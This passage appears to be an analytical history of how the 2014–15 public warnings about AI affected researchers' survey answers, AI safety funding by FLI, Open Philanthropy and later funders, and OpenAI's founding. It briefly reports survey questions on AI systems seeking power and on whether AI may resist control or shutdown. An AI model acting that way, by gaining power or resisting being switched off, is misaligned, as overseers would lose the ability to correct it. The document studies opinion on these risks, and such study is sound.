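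Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and only 11% said the problem was not real. Yet 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 8% thought it more valuable. Most respondents, in other words, accepted Russell's point and agreed with Andrew Ng that it was too early to do much about it. Asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 47% said more than at present and 11% said less. (Later reports on the same survey put the first figure at 49%.)

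AI Impacts, the Berkeley research organisation where Grace works, repeated the survey twice. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 replies from authors at the same two conferences, 17% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, added four publication venues in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. Authors from the original two conferences answered very similarly to the rest, so the added venues do not explain the changes between surveys.

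| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russell's problem is very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 47–49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability that advanced AI turns out extremely badly, e.g. human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

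Support for safety research rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise is about four times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The rise began more than a year after Gates's comments and was nearly complete three months before ChatGPT appeared, so its timing fits neither the 2014 and 2015 warnings nor ChatGPT. If the warnings contributed, they did so slowly, perhaps through research they helped to get funded. Advances in AI over those six years are at least as good an explanation.

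Researchers came to value AI safety research more, but the median respondent's estimate of the chance of disaster did not change. These results are compatible because the question defined AI safety research very broadly. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Someone who thought the extinction argument was nonsense could still want more of this work.

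Estimates also varied widely. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes no chance, while 48% gave them at least 10%. The share giving at least 10% fell to 38% in 2023, when extinction returned to the news. Grace and her co-authors also report a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That view is close to what Musk had tweeted. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the survey's target population took part.

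### Complaints about the wording and the sample

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had joined a panel in Puerto Rico, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that someone will build a machine better than humans at every task. The Amsterdam researcher Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without saying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is worth doing at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

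The answers depend on the wording. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. In 2022, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% from any advance in AI, but 10% from a failure to control AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the higher median for the narrower question shows that these estimates are rough.

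Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the 2023 survey left out conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations. The 2016 data support her suspicion. Researchers who did not reply had many more citations than those who did, and had been in the field for an average of 11.1 years, compared with 8.6. But in the 2023 survey, seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, so this skew probably did not matter much. Few fanatics seem to have replied, since only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans.

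Open Philanthropy and FLI supported the 2016 survey, and Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the later ones. The best measurements of AI safety's standing among researchers therefore come from people with a stake in it, while Etzioni, who ran the main rival poll, was an avowed opponent. These commitments may have affected which questions people thought to ask, but they are not proof that anyone manipulated the results.

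### Worries in the researchers' own words

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 written answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) was named more often than the alignment and control of AI (4.0%) or existential risk (3.4%).

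Karanam presents this as a correction to the headlines, and it does show that extinction is the main worry of very few researchers. But it does not contradict the 2023 survey, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud this year. The public answered pollsters in much the same way in 2023.

More recent studies found researchers more pessimistic, though not specifically about extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 without new precautions. However, they counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a bad enough financial crash would qualify. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic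 risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, and the new survey appeared after a year of alarming incidents and resignations, so it is weak evidence about Hawking's influence.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people to find out what divides researchers and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can simply switch them off. The other saw it as an agent that may come to resist control. Only 21% of respondents were reasonably familiar with instrumental convergence,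 which is central to Bostrom's argument. Those who knew the concept were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. This may be true, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people may read the literature because they are already worried. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who naturally knew the jargon, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

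The survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random: a calm passage by Russell, Bill Joy's warning of 2000, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news story. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their views. Only 87 people remained by that stage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that one dramatic text turns experts against AI safety or wins them over.

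### Believing the risk, valuing the work, respecting the people

A researcher can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe, want more research on preventing one, and have a low opinion of the people who do that research. The surveys cover the first two attitudes, often without distinguishing between them.

AI researchers are lukewarm on whether the danger is real. With a median estimate of 5% for extinction or something like it, respondents were far from dismissing the risk, but they were sceptical about an important step in the argument. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median respondent gave less than an even chance to only one, taking actions to gain power. Researchers support safety work much more firmly. Even in Field's sample, where 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated,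 only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

In 2023, 55% of surveyed AI researchers, slightly fewer than in 2022, said that "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstanding AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. In the same survey, 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. Each question went to a random subset of respondents, so at least roughly a quarter of researchers must have held both views. The question about misunderstanding is the closest available measure of AI safety's credibility, since nobody asked researchers whether they respected the field or whether joining it would damage a career.

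This is what one would expect if the warnings had made worriers look foolish without discrediting the research. But "people" was undefined in the question, so a respondent might have been thinking of Musk, a member of the public who had seen *The Terminator*, or a colleague working on AI safety. Only answers about safety researchers would count against the field.

### What a before-and-after comparison would need

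To measure whether the warnings changed AI researchers' views, someone would have had to survey the same researchers before and after, as with the public. Deep learning was improving over the same period, so the survey would have needed a comparison group that saw the same technical progress but heard little about Musk's and Hawking's warnings, perhaps researchers who did not follow the English-language press. It would also have needed separate questions about the danger of AI, safety research and the people involved.

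Surveying the same people before and after an event is not difficult. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people answered identically worded questions before and after a Harvard event on AI risk. AI Impacts planned to resurvey its earlier respondents in 2022 and compare their answers over time, but the first of them had answered in 2016, after the warnings of 2014 and 2015.

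The available comparison is between Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey of 29 highly cited authors and Grace's 2016 survey of 352 conference authors. The first group gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, and the second gave extremely bad outcomes a median of 5%. This difference is not evidence that concern fell, because an average normally exceeds the median when a few people give very high answers, the groups were selected differently, and the surveys defined advanced AI differently. Even matched surveys could not show what caused a change, because Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference and the victory of DeepMind's program over a Go champion all came between them.

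In the 2016 survey, a year and a half after Musk's "demon" remark, only about one in nine machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research less priority, and about as many thought the problem Russell described was not real. The warnings therefore cannot have turned very many researchers against safety work, unless the hostile ones didn't respond to the survey. Support might have been higher without the warnings, and no survey can rule that out.

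### The 2016 forecasts seen from 2026

In 2016 a common reason for not working on AI safety was the belief that advanced AI was a long way off. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and her colleagues gave AI an even chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for students, within about 34 years. They gave it an even chance of routinely proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, including thinking up the theorems, within 43 years, or by about 2059. They expected it to take at least 80 years to automate their own job.

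The forecasts about mathematics were much too slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about seven decades earlier than the 2016 estimate for automating AI researchers' jobs.

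Researchers sometimes expected progress too soon. In 2016, they predicted that a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still placed this in the future. Grace and her colleagues compared the forecast dates for 18 milestones and found that 15 had moved later since 2016. The 2016 respondents also thought an early surprise was possible, giving a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years.

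These forecasting errors weaken the case that 2015 was too early to start work on AI safety, a view that 63% of respondents more or less accepted a year later. They don't show that Hawking was right about extinction, because respondents who misjudged when a machine would prove theorems could still be right that it will do no harm.

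## Where the money for AI safety came from

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to AI safety, nearly six times what the whole field had spent the year before. His gift is the most tangible benefit anyone attributes to the warnings, because he had issued one himself, comparing AI development to "summoning the demon." Grants are also easier to trace than opinions, since donors publish dates and amounts, and Open Philanthropy published its reasons too.

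### Musk's gift and the competition it paid for

CSER (2015) announced Elon Musk's $10 million gift to FLI on 15 January, noting that Musk was one of CSER's own advisers and had just taken part in FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. FLI was to spend the money on a worldwide grants competition. Musk cited the open letter that followed the conference as his reason for giving. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement that Siegel (2015) reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. He added that he agreed with them and so was committing the money. Kumar (2015) also writes that the researchers' agreement moved him to give, in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, FLI's announcement of the winners.

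The dramatic warnings probably helped bring in the money, along with the letter, which never used the word "risk". Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" three months before the letter, so he hardly needed the signers to tell him that the problem mattered. But they could show him that respectable researchers were willing to work on it.

It is just as hard to credit the warnings for Musk's gift, because his own worry about AI explains both what he said and what he gave. If he had kept quiet in public and still gone to Puerto Rico, he could have made the same gift. Other people's warnings may have influenced him, though not Gates's, which came two weeks after the gift.

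FLI asked for proposals almost immediately. By the end of March it had received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, a response that Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, called overwhelming "given the short notice and unusual topic". Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, and said it would save the remaining $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising. About one applicant in eight received funding, and the average award was around $190,000.

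Three of the funded projects were about AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do, which bears directly on Bostrom's problem of badly specified goals. Others dealt with AI that explains its decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons. MIRI won a grant for work on superintelligent systems. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes received £1 million between them, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Each of the four institutes that Hawking and his co-authors had recommended in The Independent either ran the competition or won money from it.

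Three hundred applications do not prove that the warnings had made the subject respectable, because money attracts applicants by itself. Three days before Hawking's article appeared, Tom Dietterich said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) that grants would probably interest more academics in safety, and that funding agencies cared less about safety than about making AI more capable. He later won one of FLI's grants, for AI systems that can recognize situations their designers had not anticipated.

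FLI was ambivalent about the publicity. Its announcement, released the week the latest Terminator film opened, introduced the programme by mentioning the concerns of Gates, Musk and Hawking. Further down, Tegmark complained that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

### Open Philanthropy tops up the pot

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains how it chose the amount. Programme officer Howie Lempel and adviser Dario Amodei read the first-round applications and concluded that FLI would have to reject good ones. Musk had limited this round to $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. FLI could not have used the whole sum, because some projects lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy told FLI in about May that it would give at least $1 million, attended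 the final panel meeting in June, and then gave enough to fund every project the panel had put in the top group.

Open Philanthropy was happy with the result but had some complaints. It found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's estimate had led it to expect. FLI had also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds, perhaps because the sums no longer justified the paperwork. This may partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

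Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme a year and a half after the projects began. Daniel Dewey, who supplied many of the judgements, had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy and had not studied the projects in depth. The review is therefore rough and comes from an interested party, though it is fairly frank. Dewey singled out 13 of the 37 projects. He thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. The other nine seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they would probably not have happened without the competition.

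The rest of the money is harder to count as a gain. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would quite possibly have done similar work anyway. It thought the same of at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy, none of which it would have been keen to fund. It had also become more worried that applicants would relabel their existing research as safety research without changing it.

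FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by its grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or joined. Many of the projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Six of those had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

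The review also describes one way the open letter may have attracted government money. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic computer science, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. This happened sooner than Russell had expected. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records his view that NSF money was unlikely until a small group of researchers had met for a week or two to work out a technical framework, then spent a few years publishing it and getting results. The NSF's interest instead followed from the letter and Russell's advocacy, and nobody involved mentions Hawking or Musk.

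### Who paid for the growth between 2014 and 2016

In early 2017, Seb Farquhar estimated the field's spending for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which promotes effective altruism. He counted only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Spending in $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Growth, 2014–16 | Share of growth |
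| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 25% |
| Technical research in companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 33% |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 15% |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 4.81 | 100% |

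Spending on AI safety nearly doubled in 2015, before grantees had spent any of Musk's money. Farquhar assumed that they spent nothing that year, 37% of their grants in 2016 and the rest later, because universities take months to process a grant. The extra $1.53 million in 2015 came almost entirely from MIRI's growth and from the first safety researchers in companies.

The grants mattered a great deal in 2016. If FLI's winners spent 37% of their roughly $7 million that year, they spent $2.6 million. They accounted for most of the university spending, and the rest of their spending would have been counted in the strategy, non-profit and miscellaneous rows. Musk supplied roughly five-sixths of the grant money, so his share was about $2.2 million, or 45% of the growth since 2014. This is an upper estimate, because some of FLI's projects, such as those on weapons and jobs, may not have met Farquhar's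 definition of AI safety.

Company spending is the largest item and the least certain. Farquhar had no accounts to work from, so he asked around about how much time researchers spent on safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. The $1.60 million in 2016 therefore represents only about five people. Several had moved to DeepMind or OpenAI from MIRI, FLI or the Oxford institute. Farquhar estimated that a lightly funded researcher who made that move could cost about ten times as much without doing ten times as much work, so some of the growth in spending reflects higher pay. The warnings are unlikely to explain DeepMind's share, since its founders were worried enough to help organise the Puerto Rico conference. They are more likely to explain OpenAI's, because Musk helped to found it.

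For MIRI and the other non-profits, the figures don't show who gave the extra $0.89 million or why. New donors may have discovered MIRI through Musk's tweets or through *Superintelligence*, or its existing supporters may have become richer or more generous. A list of donors with the dates of their first gifts could settle this, but the estimates don't include one.

| Part of the growth | Amount | Can the warnings take credit? |
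| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk's share of the FLI grants | Up to $2.2m | Only if his gift counts as an effect of his own warnings |
| Open Philanthropy's share of the FLI grants | About $0.4m | Doubtful, since it was investigating AI before they began |
| Researchers in companies | $1.6m | Unlikely for DeepMind; possible for OpenAI |
| The remainder, mostly MIRI | About $0.6m | Possible but undocumented |

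How much the warnings contributed therefore depends mostly on how one classifies Musk. If his statements and his gift are treated as one intervention, it can be credited with nearly half of the growth. No donations are confirmed when counting only donors whom a warning persuaded, although MIRI may have received some.

The totals are also rough. Farquhar may have missed organisations, or counted some money twice because FLI, Oxford and others passed grants to one another. Farquhar writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the table implies 61%. FLI paid for the project behind the estimates. The conclusion that spending grew several-fold from almost nothing still holds, but differences of a few hundred thousand dollars between rows don't mean much.

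Farquhar also found no spending on outreach in 2014 or 2015, and only $170,000 in 2016, though Bostrom's book, which appears elsewhere in the budget, arguably counts as outreach. Farquhar explained that "all organisations are stepping carefully" to avoid messages that might frame the issue badly. Farquhar doesn't blame the celebrities for this caution, but one would expect people to be cautious after two years of reading about killer robots. The field may have missed out on recruits and donors because nobody approached them.

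### How Open Philanthropy made up its mind

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and the head of Open Philanthropy, first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007 but was unconvinced for years, mainly because the field lacked credibility. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's ideas and that many people he spoke to found them silly. He assumed that experts had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. In 2012 he published his best guess at the main counterargument, which was that advanced AI could be a tool that gives people information rather than an agent that pursues goals.

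He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly seemed to have no particular reason for dismissing the risk. They were uninterested, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. Russell told GiveWell much the same in February 2014. He said the subject had long been associated with science fiction and with a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked technical credentials, and that some researchers took any talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their field. Critics later accused Musk of creating these attitudes, but they already existed, though he may have made them worse.

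GiveWell interviewed Russell and two other senior researchers between February and April 2014 for Open Philanthropy's investigation, which had started in January. The other two gave it little encouragement. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), Mitchell, who chaired Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, ranked advanced AI below computer viruses and privacy as a concern. He did not expect it to be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, though he agreed that it made sense to think about it a little. Dietterich saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves explosively. CALO, a learning assistant he had helped to build, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks.

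By June, after the article in The Independent but before Bostrom's book or Musk's tweet about nuclear weapons, Open Philanthropy had a provisional ranking of global catastrophic risks. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger put biosecurity first, research on deliberately cooling the climate second and AI third, with the smallest budget of the three. He was inclined to defer to most experts, who were not worried, but had seen no rigorous public assessment that supported them. Karnofsky added a note that he was considerably keener on AI. He guessed that researchers were inactive despite a reasonable possibility that action would help, and if that proved right, he hoped "to make this cause a priority".

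This note is the strongest evidence that the warnings did not bring in Open Philanthropy's money. Karnofsky was leaning towards the cause before most of the warnings appeared. Berger mentioned that the topic was attracting attention from "some highly credentialed people", possibly Hawking and his co-authors, but GiveWell had been talking to Russell for months by then.

Karnofsky says the biggest change in his thinking came from the reception of *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed the book before publication, thought it made MIRI's arguments more carefully, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a great deal of praise, "including from public figures". Russell agreed with its central point, the published criticisms seemed weak, and no AI researcher used Karnofsky's own argument about tools and agents. Friends in machine learning told him that much of the book was new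 to their colleagues. Experts had therefore not been holding back a decisive objection, and many had never considered the question.

Only the phrase about public figures suggests that the celebrities may have played a part. Musk had recommended the book to his followers, and for someone who had taken ridicule as a sign of a bad idea, his support was slight evidence that the idea was good. But public figures were one item on a longer list, and most of the other items concerned AI researchers.

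Open Philanthropy suspended its investigation when it learned that FLI was planning the Puerto Rico conference. It sent Lempel and one of its advisers, the Stanford doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt, to attend. GiveWell's March 2015 *Open Philanthropy Project update* called the conference "a major update" and made AI risk a priority, though still in the second tier, below biosecurity and level with geoengineering and solar storms that could damage power grids.

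### What it made of the experts, and of the publicity

In March 2015 GiveWell took the open letter as fairly clear evidence that many relevant experts saw real risks and wanted research on them. By August, Open Philanthropy was less sure what the signers had meant. It reasoned that if they meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger weren't doing so, which was also a reason to prepare. Sceptics could fairly object that either reading of a signature leads to the same conclusion. But the argument isn't quite unfalsifiable, because prominent researchers could have refused to sign and given good reasons, and Open Philanthropy had looked for such reasons.

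Musk's $10 million gift initially made Open Philanthropy more hesitant to fund AI safety, because it prefers causes that other donors neglect. In March, it was unsure what would be left to fund. Karnofsky later wrote that AI safety might have stopped being neglected just as he came to see the case for it. The 300 applications helped remove this doubt, since their requests totaled far more than Musk was offering.

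Personal ties are another possible explanation for the decision. Open Philanthropy disclosed that MIRI's former director now worked for GiveWell, that his successor shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and that one of its own analysts had worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. These ties grew out of a community that had discussed AI risk for years, and they make it more plausible that Open Philanthropy would have taken up the cause without Hawking's warnings.

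In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority, chiefly because Karnofsky had come to think there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) describes going from sceptic to advocate, and gives the reception of the book and the reports from Puerto Rico as reasons. His account agrees with what Open Philanthropy had published in 2014 and 2015, which makes it less likely that he tidied it up in hindsight.

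The same documents contain a criticism of the publicity. Karnofsky believed that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to some inaccurate coverage. He feared this would lead to premature regulation, which might slow useful systems or drive research abroad. He also feared that AI researchers who opposed such regulation would turn against anyone who discussed the risks. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy had guessed that funding research would make bad regulation less likely, because officials would see less need to step in if computer scientists were visibly working on the problem. By 2016 Karnofsky thought premature regulation was "already a live risk", and he wanted to support people who could advise governments credibly, even if their advice was to do nothing.

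So the field's most important donor thought the alarm had done some harm, and responded by giving more. To check whether researchers had become hostile, its staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside their usual circle, deliberately including likely critics, and 25 agreed. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few prominent people who were probably sceptical declined. Most of the 25 hadn't thought much about the risks and were broadly supportive of the plans. The refusals make the sample too friendly to prove much, but it doesn't suggest that Musk had turned the profession against the subject.

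*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2016, describes AI risk as an obsession of effective altruists that reached the mainstream when Musk and Hawking spoke up, and says Karnofsky then came on board. That order is misleading, given his note of June 2014. The article also shows how fast funding was growing. Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had just granted $5.5 million to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley. This brought its total for AI risk to about $7.5 million, more than Musk had put into FLI's first round. By then Musk was putting his own effort and money into OpenAI.

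### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has an exact total for AI safety funding today. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that its tables count some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave away about $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, but the bulletin could not determine how much went to AI safety because some of those grants are not public.

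The available figures for recent funding are far larger than those for 2016. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, put about $29 million into AI in 2025, or 86% of its funding that year, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million that year, more than twice its 2024 figure. Even with a little overlap, these two sums total roughly 14 times Farquhar's estimate for the whole field in 2016, and they exclude Coefficient Giving.

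Growth then accelerated. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubles this increase to estimate the full year's growth, which gives about $354 million. That assumes the second half of the year would match the first, and a few huge gifts could make the estimate badly wrong. Another grant-maker, Macroscopic Ventures, said it planned to donate $100 million in 2026.

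Governments and companies now contribute too. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the total had reached £27 million by the time it announced the first 60 grants. The backers include its Canadian counterpart, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In 2014, Russell thought government money was years away.

AI safety may still receive much more money. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that about $370 billion of philanthropic assets could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. Only part of those assets can be turned into cash, only part of the cash will reach charities soon, and most of it will go to other causes, so Chuzeville uses a model to estimate what would be left for AI safety. The forecast depends on donors who haven't yet decided, but it helps explain why people in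 the field now ask how much money they could use well.

Probably well under a third of today's AI safety funding grew out of Musk's 2015 gift. By Farquhar's figures, the gift paid for up to $2.2 million of the $6.56 million that the field spent in 2016, or about a third. That share would carry over to today's money if all later funding had grown in proportion out of that year's work, but it didn't. Tallinn was giving before the warnings, and Open Philanthropy had already begun its investigation. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Longview's running total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026 alone, nearly 18 times Musk's gift and more than eleven years after it. AI's progress since 2022 explains increases of that size and date far better than the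 gift does.

The early grants may have done more for the field's people than for its later budgets. In 2016 Karnofsky had money to give but saw few projects ready for it. By then FLI's competition had funded early work by Russell, Paul Christiano and Owain Evans, and had supported a workshop that Steinhardt ran at a leading machine-learning conference. Dewey went from helping to run the competition to managing Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk. Amodei, who read the applications in 2015, now heads one of the companies that fund the Alignment Project. Some of these people would have worked on safety anyway, and several already were before Musk gave anything. But donors who arrived after ChatGPT found researchers and institutions they could fund. The field of 2014, with two main institutes and $1.75 million a year, could not have spent a hundredth of their money.

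## The part the warnings played in founding OpenAI

Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on making AI safe, and then $38 million to OpenAI, which set out to build AI as capable as people. He helped found OpenAI in December 2015, less than 14 months after his remark about summoning the demon. By the spring of 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against it.

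The warnings may therefore have put more money into building AI than into making it safe, and may even have hastened the danger they described. They could have hastened it only if OpenAI's founders believed them and founded OpenAI because of them, and if OpenAI then made powerful AI arrive sooner.

Much of the evidence comes from the lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, which accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business. On 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The court never ruled on what the founders had intended or promised, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. But the case made many of the founders' private emails public. The emails from 2015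 are better evidence of motive than the testimony, because by 2026 several witnesses had fortunes at stake. However, only a selection of the emails was released, and parts are blacked out.

### What the founders feared

In early 2015 Altman, who was running the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He repeated Bostrom's argument that a machine could harm people without malice, and compared this to the way people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology, and thanked Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, among others, for reading drafts.

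Altman took the same view in private. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this exchange and a June message in which Altman said that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

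Altman and Musk evidently believed that AI might be catastrophic, but it is less clear that the famous warnings convinced them. Musk was giving the warnings himself, and Altman credited Bostrom's book, which Musk had recommended to his followers. Neither the blog post nor the emails mention Hawking.

The warnings may have done more to bring Musk and Altman together. After 2014, anyone looking for a rich backer who feared AI would have thought of Musk. By June the two were discussing a public letter on regulation, and Altman wanted a board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. Altman also proposed holding back the letter until the laboratory was under way.

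OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December in much milder terms. It said that human-level AI could bring enormous benefits but could also "damage society if built or used incorrectly", and it did not mention extinction. Musk had told Altman three days earlier that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent", so its tone is weak evidence of what he feared. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced a version stating that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The text now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" and does not contain "safe" or "safety" anywhere else.

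### Google, and who would control AI

The main rival explanation for OpenAI's founding is Google's lead in AI, which Altman mentioned in his first email. On its own, though, that lead was a reason to stay out. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because competing with Google looked hopeless (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He needed another reason to try, and the belief that a great deal depended on who built advanced AI first would have given him one.

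Musk gave the jury a simpler story. He said he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as the AI survived, then called him a "speciesist". Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult. If so, fear of extinction was the direct cause. But Musk told the story about a decade later in support of his own lawsuit, and in the emails Altman, not Musk, proposes the project.

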